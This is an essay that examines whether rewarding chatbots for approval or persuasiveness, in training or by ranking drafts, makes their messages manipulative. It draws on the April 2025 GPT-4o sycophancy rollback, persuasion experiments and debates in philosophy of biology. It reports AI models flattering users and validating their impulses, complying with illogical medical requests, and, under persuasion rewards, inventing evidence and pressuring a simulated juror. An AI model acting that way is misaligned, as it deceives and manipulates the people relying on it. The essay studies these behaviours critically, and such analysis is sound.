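The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added a reward for users' clicks and changes meant to make better use of memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. These effects would matter most to people who came to the chatbot upset or undecided, and much less to someone converting miles to kilometres. OpenAI published no figures for how often the behaviour occurred or with whom, so its account does not show how unevenly the effects fell. It said that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was true in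 general.

OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, so their approval influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason for the release.

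The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night, to limit the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions but not its weights. If this worked as intended, the replies became less sycophantic, while the history of ratings behind them stayed the same. Under a causal-history account based only on whether ratings shaped the weights, Saturday's and Monday's replies would therefore be classified the same way.

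After OpenAI withdrew the update, users still had a model trained partly on approval, because OpenAI had used clicks in other training too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in future. Long-term satisfaction is still an effect on users, but it may be a better guide to whether advice was good, because a person who followed bad advice has had time to find out.

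### Sycophancy since then

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Outside researchers continued to find sycophancy in many models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises several tests published in 2025. In one, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In another, models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented as their own. In others, models changed their position when users argued with them.

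These results describe models available in 2025 or earlier. Developers have released many new models since, so the results do not show how sycophantic the chatbots of late 2026 are. The 100% figure is a maximum for one kind of request, and it does not measure how the same models respond to a request that makes sense.

Even an up-to-date average would leave out what a particular user most needs to know, which is their own risk. Suppose a new test finds that a model endorses users' false beliefs in 2% of conversations. Every user might run a 2% risk in each conversation, or the model might do it in every conversation with one person in fifty and never with anyone else, which is closer to what Williams and colleagues found. In the second case, the homeowner can learn almost nothing about the paragraph on the screen from the average until someone finds out what triggers the behaviour and whether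 a question about refinancing does.

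## The same reward applied in training and at generation

To test whether the timing of selection itself matters, one can start with a single model and prompt and apply the same reward separately in training and at generation.

Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the homeowner. The plain answer gives the figures, the warm answer adds encouragement, and the flattering answer praises the homeowner's financial sense and exaggerates the savings. A reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The developer can train the model on these scores with β = 1, or leave the weights unchanged and send the highest-scoring of four drafts.

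| Answer | Reward | Original model | After training (β = 1) | Best of 4 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 60% | 28% | 13% |
| Warm | 1 | 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Flattering | 2 | 10% | 34% | 34% |

Training multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward), which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and then divides by their total of 2.15. Best-of-4 selection sends the plain answer only if all four drafts are plain, which has a probability of 0.6^4, or 0.13. It sends the flattering answer if at least one draft is flattering, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.34. The warm answer gets the remaining 0.53.

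The two systems give the flattering answer about equally often, but the plain answer is more than twice as common after training as under best-of-4, so the two policies are quite different. The flattery rates match only because of the particular numbers in this example. If the flattering answer scored 5 instead of 2, training would raise its probability to 91%, while best-of-4 would still send it 34% of the time, because best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the answers.

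No other value of β would make training on these scores reproduce best-of-4. Because the scores are evenly spaced, training must multiply the odds of warm against plain and the odds of flattering against warm by the same factor. Best-of-4 multiplies the first by 8.1 but the second by only 2.0. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates training on the same scores, with a β that shrinks as the number of drafts grows, but the three-answer example shows that this approximation can fail.

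The match becomes exact if the developer changes the reward. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) prove that for any number of drafts n there is a reward for which the optimum of approval training is exactly the best-of-n policy, with β equal to 1/(n−1). A reply's reward is the logarithm of the share of the original model's replies that score no higher, plus a correction that matters only when individual replies are quite likely, as they are in the example. There, β stays at 1 and the scores 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 2.09 and 2.77, so the step from plain to warm is about three times the step from warm to flattering. Sessa and colleagues point out that a reward of this kind mainly trains a model to avoid bad replies, and does less to make it seek the very best ones.

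### Training the search into the weights

Best-of-n selection takes a lot of computation, so developers would like a model whose single draft is as good as the best of many. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a training method for this. It adjusts the model's weights until the probability of each reply is close to its probability under best-of-n. The model learns partly by imitating drafts that won a comparison and partly by reinforcement, with a reward based on rank.

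Developers don't need to draw many drafts per prompt to do this. Taking the best of two drafts from a model that already behaves like best-of-2 is the same as taking the best of four from the original. In the example, one round of training on two-draft comparisons would give the plain, warm and flattering answers probabilities of 36%, 45% and 19%. A second round from there would give 13%, 53% and 34%, which matches the best-of-4 column of the table, even though neither round compared more than two drafts at a time. If every round reproduced best-of-2 exactly, ten rounds would be equivalent to taking the best of 1,024 drafts from the original model.

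The practical version of the method draws three replies to each prompt, one from the model in training and two from a slowly updated copy of it. The model's reply receives a penalty if it scores below both of the copy's replies, and the model also learns to imitate the copy's higher-scoring reply. Google used this algorithm on several publicly released models, including Gemma 1.1. The paper's experiments aimed to improve summaries and conversation, not persuasion, but the method works with any score.

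Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give another reason to copy best-of-n. No policy with the same KL divergence from the original model has a win rate against the original more than about one percentage point higher than best-of-n's. They then tried to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-n.

Their results depended heavily on the training method. Training the model to imitate the best of eight drafts should in theory reproduce best-of-8, but it improved the model only marginally. Another method trained the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the best and worst drafts for each prompt. The model could do this by making both drafts less likely, as long as the worst fell further, and it drifted towards very long replies. Combining the two methods came much closer to best-of-8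 than either did alone. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a later method, Faster WIND, which is meant to speed up the repeated rounds.

A real model therefore only approximates the best-of-n policy. The argument below assumes that the two match perfectly. The further training falls short of that match, the weaker the argument is.

### The argument from equal probabilities

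Suppose a company trains a model's weights to reproduce the results of the twelve-draft system's search, and succeeds completely. The new system writes one paragraph and sends it. Each possible paragraph has the same chance of reaching the homeowner as it had when the company ranked twelve drafts.

The homeowner's chance of receiving a misleading paragraph has not changed. If it was 34% before, it is still 34%, and for much the same reason, which is that a scoring program rated paragraphs like it as persuasive. The company has only moved the scoring from the moment of the reply to some months earlier. If that change makes no difference to whether a message is manipulative, then either both systems make a given paragraph manipulative or neither does.

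The part about the explanation is essential because equal probabilities alone would not be enough. By an extraordinary fluke, a model not trained for persuasion might produce the same paragraphs with the same probabilities. On a causal-history account, that model's messages would not count as manipulative, since nothing in its past was selected for its effect on anyone. People who hold such an account can therefore accept that two systems have equal probabilities and still judge them differently, provided their histories differ in a relevant way. It is harder for them to reach the same verdict about the trained system as about the fluke model, because the trained system shares a reward with the system it replaced.

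The argument rules out only the position that the ranked paragraph is manipulative and the identical paragraph from the matching trained model is not. It leaves open whether both are manipulative or neither is. People who are confident that ranking drafts by persuasiveness makes the winning draft manipulative will conclude that training can make a message manipulative too. Others may be sure that nothing is wrong with a single draft that no program ranked, and they can use the same argument to conclude that nothing is wrong with the twelve-draft system either.

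It also compares the systems one reply at a time. Under best-of-4, the homeowner receives the plain answer only when all four drafts are plain, so the ranking did not affect which kind of answer was sent. Anyone who thinks the plain answer is untainted for this reason should say the same when the matching trained model writes it. One can therefore treat the two routes alike and still condemn only the flattering answer.

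### Differences that might matter

The most obvious difference is that training scored answers to other people's questions, months before this homeowner asked. But the delay alone cannot make the difference. Suppose a company writes twelve drafts tonight for each of a thousand common mortgage questions, stores the winning drafts and sends them to customers tomorrow. Each stored draft is still selected, like the winning page in Klenk's A/B-testing example, even though customers receive it a day later.

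But suppose the company then trains a model on the stored winners and deletes them. The homeowner receives a new paragraph that was never compared with alternatives, because selection acted on a way of writing rather than on this text. A causal-history account could exclude this case by requiring that the text itself won a comparison. Under that requirement, however, changing a few words of a stored winner would stop it from counting as manipulative, which seems too easy.

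The argument applies only if the two systems' probabilities match on the homeowner's own question, and training on other questions cannot guarantee that. The scoring program might respond to a detail of this conversation that doesn't affect the trained model, and the two systems would then give different answers.

A scoring program that ranks drafts for a particular reader has learned from other people, just as a model trained on raters' judgments has. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built learned from earlier participants, and it chose replies for new participants by reading the conversation so far, which a trained model also does. They also gave the system personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions age, ideology and party. This raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. At least in those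 conversations, most of the persuasive effect did not depend on knowing who the reader was.

An investigator can read the eleven losing drafts if the company keeps them, but cannot read the alternatives that a trained model might have written. If the company still has the original model, the investigator can use it to write twelve new drafts, score them and see what score the homeowner's paragraph would have had to beat. The difference in records affects what people can prove, but it probably doesn't affect whether a message is manipulative. If it did, a company could clear its messages by deleting the losing drafts.

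Finally, whoever runs the twelve-draft system could have left the ranking out. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts it as an advantage of best-of-n that a developer can apply it immediately and change its target by updating only the reward model. A mortgage broker who rents a trained chatbot can't remove the reward's influence this way and may not know how the developer trained it. This matters a great deal for blame, and on Klenk's intentional definition it might mean that the broker manipulates nobody. But the developer could have left the reward out of training months earlier. The difference shifts responsibility from the broker to the developer and is no reason to judge the paragraph more favorably.

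Only the point about past questions concerns how the message was produced. It gives us reason to ask how closely a particular paragraph resembles the responses rewarded in training, but not to conclude that no reply from a trained model is manipulative.

### An experiment that used both routes

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested both training and selection at generation on the same models, with people as the audience. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group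 who had no such conversation.

A month after participants had a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The second experiment compared the two routes. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Participants talked to a model with best-of-n selection, a model trained to imitate persuasive conversations, a model with both, or a model with neither. The model with neither moved opinion by 7.3 points. The last row of the table compares two versions of GPT-4o from the third experiment.

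| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of at least 12 drafts, against a single draft | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, against no such training | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Choosing among drafts made the Llama models about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Imitation made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. The researchers found no sign that combining the two methods did better or worse than the sum of their separate effects.

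Imitation is a weak way of putting selection into the weights, as Gui and colleagues found with winning drafts. The Llama models saw only successful conversations, with no reward and no failures for comparison, so nothing in the training showed which features had made a conversation succeed. Some of those conversations may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. The results therefore don't establish that selection for persuasion works at generation and fails in training. A fair test of the argument from equal probabilities would train a model to match the replies that the reward model picks, which this experiment did not do.

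The result is still awkward for anyone who thinks that every message with selection for persuasion in its past is tainted. The researchers trained the imitation-trained models on examples chosen for having changed people's minds, so on this view the models' messages are tainted. Yet those messages were not measurably more persuasive than those of models without this training, and more of their claims were true.

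#### Why the persuasive replies were less accurate

The researchers found some evidence that the loss of accuracy did not come from the reward model picking false claims for their persuasiveness. When they told the large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims.

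The total number of claims was a much better predictor. Choosing among drafts added an average of 1.15 checkable claims to a conversation with the Llama models. The most successful of eight instructions on how to persuade told the model to focus on facts and evidence. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A program did most of the fact-checking, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers.

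*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But after coaching, the human experts matched an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

One would expect rational persuasion to consist of facts and evidence, and the account that Pepp and her co-authors propose does not count information that helps people think as manipulative. But nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation. If people respond to the quantity of evidence and not to its quality, a selected reply may bypass their judgement even though it looks like an argument. The experiments measured how far opinions moved, which doesn't show whether the replies helped people think or bypassed their judgement.

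#### The newer models

Choosing among drafts made much less difference for models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It had no detectable effect on these models in the second experiment, and it added 0.80 points in the third, with twenty drafts at each turn. The average gain was 0.63 points, compared with a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that such models may write more similar drafts, leaving less variation for the reward model to select from. If so, most of what made these replies persuasive was already in the weights, and a causal-history account limited to the ranking would leave it out.

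The two versions of GPT-4o also show that training can change how persuasive a model is by at least as much as ranking drafts at generation does. The researchers treat the versions as equal in scale and different only in OpenAI's post-training. The versions differed in persuasiveness by 3.50 points, more than ranking drafts added for either group of models.

It is much less clear that the newer version became more persuasive through selection for effect. OpenAI has not published enough detail about its training methods to settle this, and a model might become more persuasive because its developer rewarded longer or more detailed answers for other reasons. The newer version dates from 27 March 2025, before the sycophantic update that OpenAI released and withdrew at the end of April, so that update did not cause the 12.53-point drop in accuracy.

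The public account of the study doesn't clearly distinguish the two routes. The University of Oxford quotes Hackenburg as saying that small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The small Llama model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, rising from roughly 6 points to 9. But training it on persuasive conversations didn't work. The gain came from using a reward model, itself a specially trained version of GPT-4o, to choose among the small model's drafts.

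The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel. The researchers argue that comparisons between methods should carry over to other people better than the exact sizes of the effects. The comparisons may not carry over from politics to mortgages, since far fewer people have settled views on refinancing than on politics.

### Reinforcement learning for persuasion

Later work suggests that Hackenburg and colleagues' weak result for training is partly due to their method. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also tested training a model to imitate persuasive examples, and found that it did make the model more persuasive to human participants. Their attitudes moved by 0.178 on the study's scale after talking to a model with this training, 73% more than the 0.103 for a model trained only on conspiracy material. The result may differ partly because the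 study started with a deliberately misaligned model. The study also tried training on pairs of better and worse replies, but cautions that this method may not directly reward a change in attitude.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning and rewarded them directly for changing a belief. The models played the prosecutor in criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any evidence the model made up. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for writing in the right format.

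Against a juror who began with a 10% probability of convicting, a model with 4 billion parameters raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also pressed harder, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", and misrepresented real evidence more often. They also invented more facts when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two situations they had not been trained on.

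Wei and colleagues examined which strategies went with a larger change in the juror's belief. Making things up and applying pressure ranked near the top, but so did logical argument. Nobody had rewarded the models for making things up as such, since the reward did not distinguish between these strategies.

The juror in these trials was a language model, which also counted the made-up claims and the other misaligned strategies. It may be much easier to fool with invented evidence than a person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive to people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* relies even more heavily on its simulated listener, since it takes the reward from probabilities inside the listener model, which no developer could do with a human audience.

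Wei and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can change more than the probabilities of a model's messages. The researchers asked the models whether specific made-up claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the claims were made up. They also did worse when the question came in the middle of a trial than when it came separately. Some of the made-up claims were therefore probably mistakes and not lies. Ranking drafts could not have caused this decline, because it leaves the model that writes them unchanged. By contrast, the effects of training remain in the model after a company stops training it for persuasion.

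Extra training restored the models' ability to spot fabrications to near-perfect accuracy, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Teaching them good habits before reinforcement learning helped at first, but the effect faded once they were trained on the reward for changed belief. Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each type of misaligned strategy used in a trial, such strategies fell by more than half, although the models gained much less persuasive power from training.

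## Whether the selection of a model explains a single message

Wei and colleagues counted made-up claims over many trials, which is a good way to find out what training did to a model. The homeowner, however, has only one paragraph. Causal-history accounts require an explanation of why that paragraph occurred. A history of ratings primarily explains why the model has its weights, so a further step is needed to explain why the model produced the paragraph.

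Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. They agree that natural selection can explain why a trait is common in a species, but disagree about whether it can also explain why a particular animal has that trait. The applications to language models below are extrapolations from their arguments about organisms.

### Pupils admitted to a classroom

In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, Elliott Sober gave the best-known argument that selection cannot explain why an individual has a particular trait. Suppose a school admits children to a classroom only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, a child in the room, can. Sam could already read at that level before the school admitted him, and he would have been able to even if it had turned him away.

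Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends Sober with another example. Rose always has blue-eyed partners because she strongly prefers them. Her taste doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes, since his eyes would be blue whatever she liked. On this view, natural selection doesn't explain why an individual has its traits either; only inheritance and development do.

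Best-of-n selection resembles the classroom, since the ranking explains why the homeowner sees a particular draft but not why the model wrote it. This may seem to undermine the clearest case for causal-history accounts.

The ranking can explain why the homeowner received a paragraph without the warning about paying interest for longer, even if it does not explain why the draft lacked that warning. Similarly, Rose's taste explains why she has a blue-eyed partner, but not why Thom's eyes are blue. I think explaining what the homeowner received is enough, because the complaint is about the message she was sent, and nobody objects to a draft that stays in the system's memory.

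Sober's argument is a stronger objection to the puzzle's claim that ratings help to bring about every reply. Something can explain why a thing exists without explaining what it is like. In Sober's example, his sweet tooth explains why a waiter brings him dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, describes a tempting argument with the same flaw as the puzzle's claim. The argument is that selection for a trait helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce, so it helps to explain why the organism exists, and therefore why it has the trait. By that reasoning, if my ancestors benefited from having an appendix, their appendixes would help to explain why I have an opposable thumb.

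Suppose a company keeps a chatbot in service because users rate its warmth highly, and someone asks it to do a long division. The ratings helped to bring about the reply, because the company would have withdrawn the model without them, but they do not explain why the chatbot answered 17 rather than 18. Anyone who says that ratings explain a message therefore has to specify the alternative they are comparing it with. For example, they might say that ratings explain why a chatbot gave advice without a warning rather than the same advice with one.

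### Selection that builds on itself

Karen Neander objected that Sober had considered only single-step selection. Natural selection is usually cumulative, meaning that new variants arise among the descendants of organisms that selection favored earlier. It therefore affects which variants arise, as well as which survive. A complex organ needs many small changes, and they are much more likely to occur together if selection has already made the earlier ones common.

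Repeated training can work in this way. Suppose 10% of a model's answers about refinancing open with a compliment, 10% leave out the warning and 10% end with a firm recommendation. If these features occur independently, one answer in a thousand has all three. Twelve drafts have only a 1.2% chance of including such an answer, and ranking can only select from those drafts.

Now suppose raters like all three features, and each round of training triples the odds of each one.

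| Rounds of training | Answers with any one feature | Answers with all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 42% |
| 4 | 90% | 73% |

After four rounds, most single drafts have the whole combination. The ratings are a large part of why the model writes such answers at all.

Repeated selection differs less from a single step of selection in language models than in organisms, because the original model could already have produced an answer with all three features. If it writes 1,024 drafts, the equivalent of ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 training, the chance that at least one has all three is 64%. Repeated selection makes rare answers practical to obtain, but a large enough single search would also find them.

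Neander's defenders still have to show that cumulative selection explains the traits of an individual. According to Witteveen, their claim requires that under different selection, the same animal would have had different parents and inherited a different trait from them. Many philosophers think this is impossible, because different parents would have produced a different animal. Witteveen adds that even someone who rejects this view must show that a change in selection would have given the same animal different parents.

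A similar question arises about what "this message" means. It could mean these exact words, in which case no other history could have given the message different content, because different words would have made it a different message. It could also mean the answer the homeowner receives tonight, which could easily have been different. The second meaning is the useful one here because complaints about manipulation concern what reached a person. It lets us ask whether different training would have led to a different answer without first settling what makes an animal the same animal.

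### Two causes of the same omission

Birch accepts Sober's assumption about parents for the sake of argument and disputes a different premise. Sober's argument implies that selection explains why an animal has one trait rather than another only if that animal would have had the other trait under the opposite selection. Birch thinks this test is too strict whenever two causes rule out the same alternative.

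He imagines trying to travel from London to Paris when there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got him to Paris. The test therefore implies that neither problem explains why he is stuck in London, although any sensible explanation would mention both.

His biological example is a dark moth whose parents carried the gene for dark colouring. Predators or other pressures kill pale moths so quickly that parents with the pale gene would have died before breeding. So it is false that this moth would have been pale if its parents had been, because it would never have existed. Sober's test therefore implies, absurdly, that the parents' genes do not help to explain the moth's colour.

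The same problem could arise in a chatbot's training. Suppose raters prefer answers without the warning about interest, and a separate reward for short answers also discourages it. Either reward alone would have removed the warning, so on the strict test neither explains its absence. A company could then avoid having its ratings count as responsible by adding another reward that also discourages the warning.

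Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we construct the most plausible story in which the other thing happened, then look for the actual events that would have had to be different. For the trip to Paris, those events are the leaves and the strike. For an insect that resembles a stick rather than a leaf, they include past selection, because insects halfway between the two would have been easy to spot and not survived.

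The procedure separates replies that the puzzle treats alike. Suppose a model nearly always ends financial answers with a firm recommendation because raters disliked "it depends". In the most plausible story where the homeowner reads "it depends" instead, the raters had different tastes, so the ratings help to explain the recommendation. In the most plausible story where the model answers the long division with 18, it probably makes an arithmetical slip. The raters' tastes don't have to change, so the ratings do not help to explain why the model wrote 17.

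The procedure requires a good deal of judgement. If the model still wrote "it depends" in 40% of its answers, the most plausible story might be that the software happened to draw different tokens after the same training. Witteveen also rejects Birch's use of the procedure. He argues that asking why one thing is true rather than another takes certain facts for granted, and that Sober's critics have misunderstood this.

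### One model, altered many times

Both sides of this dispute consider selection among separate individuals, but approval training usually has one model, whose weights the developer adjusts thousands of times. A better classroom comparison is a teacher who praises Sam whenever he reads a word correctly, until he can read. The teaching explains why Sam can read. Sober never denied this, since he says that development explains individual traits.

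Witteveen discusses a case in which selection and development combine. Suppose an animal develops a trait normally only if a high enough proportion of the other members of its species have a certain trait, and selection keeps that proportion high enough. Selection then affects how the animal develops. Witteveen classifies this explanation as developmental, with selection as one component, and accepts that such explanations can apply to an individual.

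The same description fits approval training. Raters choose between replies, and their choices change the model that later writes to the homeowner. Sober therefore gives no support to the claim that ratings never explain a reply.

His argument does apply when a company chooses between finished models, as OpenAI does in its user trials before a release. Users' approval may explain why the public has a flattering model and not another candidate, but it does not explain why that model flatters, because it already did so before the trial.

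Klenk's functional reading of "aim" requires a model's behaviour to have a purpose, and it is less obvious that adjusting one model gives its behaviour one. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* starts from the theory that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. Deterring biting flies may be a function of a zebra's stripes, but entertaining tourists is not. Many philosophers who hold this theory extend it to learning by trial and error. When an animal tries several actions and comes to repeat the one that produced food, that action then has the function of getting food.

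Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, is more cautious because she thinks selection requires something like copying. At a minimum, an earlier item must help cause a later one, and the later item must have some of its features because the earlier one had them. When a pigeon learns to peck a button for food, one peck does not obviously produce the next. Both come from the pigeon's brain, much as two blood cells come from the same bone marrow. But a mother's heart does not directly produce her child's heart either, and we still count the two hearts as part of one lineage. Kingsbury concludes that learning by trial and error may sometimes be selection.

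Her conditions are useful for replies because they concern particular features. A rated answer can change the weights and so help cause the homeowner's paragraph. If the paragraph opens with a compliment because earlier answers that opened with compliments got good ratings, the compliment meets the conditions. The $4,800 figure does not meet them if it comes from the homeowner's question.

Kingsbury also points out that people acquire many beliefs without selection. She imagines learning from a book that Paris is the capital of France, without trying out any alternatives. A language model's first round of training is similar in one respect, because the model learns to predict text that already names Paris, and nobody rates its attempts.

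Garson thinks a thing can acquire a function without being copied, by surviving where a competitor did not. His main example is the connections between brain cells. If experimenters cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes for some months, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If they blind both eyes, the cells stay responsive to both, so disuse alone cannot explain the first result. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. Garson thinks a connection that grows stronger without competition can at most have a function it already had amplified.

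Garson's theory requires competition, and when a developer adjusts the weights of a single model, the competition is among its possible replies rather than among models. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to one, so training can make a complimentary answer more likely only by making other answers less likely. However, Garson offers his theory for biological functions, and applying it to software is questionable.

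### A purpose inherited from the mechanism

Nobody rated the homeowner's paragraph during training, because it did not exist until the model wrote it. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions covers new items like this. In her terms, pumping blood is a heart's direct function because it helped earlier hearts survive and spread. Millikan explains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a new item can have a derived function, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it.

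Kingsbury illustrates the idea with beliefs about jaffas, a kind of sweet. Our ancestors had no jaffas, so evolution cannot have selected the belief "This is a jaffa". But it may have selected the mechanisms that form beliefs, and on Millikan's theory the new belief gets its function from them. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory basing functions on past selection needs this idea. Garson accepts derived functions but thinks they are a needlessly complicated way to explain new connections in the brain.

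If derived functions apply to language models, a reply that no rater saw can still have the purpose of pleasing people. Suppose training gave a model the habit of complimenting users because raters enjoyed compliments. When the model tells the homeowner that refinancing is a smart thing to ask about, the sentence is new but gets its purpose from that habit.

The compliment keeps this purpose even if it irritates the homeowner. Millikan notes that mechanisms sometimes work in abnormal conditions and produce things that cannot do what they are for. A badly deformed heart, for example, is still for pumping blood. This kind of purpose may satisfy Klenk's aim clause, but it is not enough for Pepp and her co-authors unless the compliment also tends to bypass people's judgement.

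The answer then depends on which mechanism produced the message. If the mechanism is the whole model, and its developer rewarded approval among other things, every reply inherits the purpose of pleasing people, including the one about lentil soup. A thing can have several functions, so if the developer also rewarded correctness, every reply has the purpose of being correct too. If the mechanism is a particular habit, the compliment and the division can have different purposes. I think habits are the better choice, because they can explain why one part of a reply appeared without implying the same about the other parts.

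We also cannot add up the purposes of the parts to get the purpose of the whole. Kingsbury imagines a handle, a cog and a blade, each made for some other device, that come together by accident and happen to open cans. Each part has its own function, but the assembled object is not for opening cans. Similarly, a paragraph could contain a compliment and a firm recommendation, each there to please, without the paragraph as a whole having the purpose of getting anyone to refinance.

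*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) raises a different problem for inherited purposes. It accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them may both have functions, but denies that intentions have purposes only because of those functions. A doctor's wish to be liked may have evolved because it helped her ancestors keep allies, and it may be part of the reason she explains things kindly. But it doesn't follow that the purpose of her explanation is to gain an ally. If a chatbot has something like intentions of its own, its messages may also have purposes that differ from what training rewarded.

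### What can be measured for one message

Philosophical argument can settle what kind of explanation we need, but we have to measure whether training favoured a given paragraph. One way to do this is with the log-probability ratio, the log of the paragraph's probability after training divided by its probability before. In the earlier comparison with best-of-4, training changed the probability of the plain answer from 60% to 28%, the warm one from 30% to 38% and the flattering one from 10% to 34%, giving log ratios of −0.77, +0.23 and +1.23.

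The original model would have flattered about 10 of every 100 homeowners, and the trained model flatters about 34. Even if all 10 are among the 34, the other 24 would have received a different answer without the training. So the training changed the answer for at least 71% of the people who receive flattery. The corresponding minimum is 21% for the warm answer and zero for the plain answer, because the reward led the model to send the plain answer to fewer people than before.

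The ratings can have an influence even when the ratio is negative. In the earlier example with a vague answer, training made clear advice slightly less likely overall but still favoured it over vague advice. As with Sober's cake and ice cream, the explanation depends on the alternative. The ratings help explain why the homeowner got clear advice rather than vague advice, but they made clear advice less likely relative to the compliment.

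A positive ratio is weak evidence by itself. The average ratio over a trained model's own replies is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so a typical reply will have a positive ratio after almost any training, including training on correct sums. Comparing the paragraph with a version that differs in one respect is more informative.

#### Comparing word by word

The log ratio for a whole reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so an investigator can see how much each part of the reply contributes. Suppose the original model would open with "Great question!" 1% of the time and the trained model does so 40% of the time. The opening contributes the logarithm of 40, or about +3.7. If the rest of the reply contributes −1.5, the total is +2.2, even though training made the advice after the opening less likely.

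In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared language models with versions that developers had trained to act as assistants. At each point in an assistant's reply, they checked how likely the original model was to produce the same next token. The two models agreed at most positions, and the differences were mostly in style, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers. This suggests that much of a typical reply could have come from a model without the later training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of ratings, because developers also train assistants to imitate good answers. The result also may not hold for models trained with newer methods.

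Agreement between the models on a word also doesn't show that training had no effect on it, because the original model predicts each word from the text the trained model has already written. After "You should definitely", both models may give "refinance" a similarly high probability, so its log ratio is near zero. But without training, the model might never have begun the sentence that way. A small change early in a reply can therefore lead to later words that look unaffected by training.

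An omission is even easier to miss, because a missing warning has no tokens to compare. Only comparing the message with a version that includes the warning can reveal it.

#### Tracing a reply to training examples

Influence functions instead estimate how a model's output would change if its developer had given one training example slightly more weight. They compare the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights with the direction that would make the reply more likely, correcting for an estimate of how the rest of the training would counteract the change. If the two directions agree after this correction, the example made the reply more likely. In principle, an investigator could find that the compliment to the homeowner was influenced more by a set of well-rated restaurant recommendations than by any answer about mortgages.

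Grosse and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They traced outputs to pretraining text, not to people's ratings. Ratings are harder to trace in the usual form of RLHF because they affect the language model only through a reward model, so an investigator would have to follow their influence through both models.

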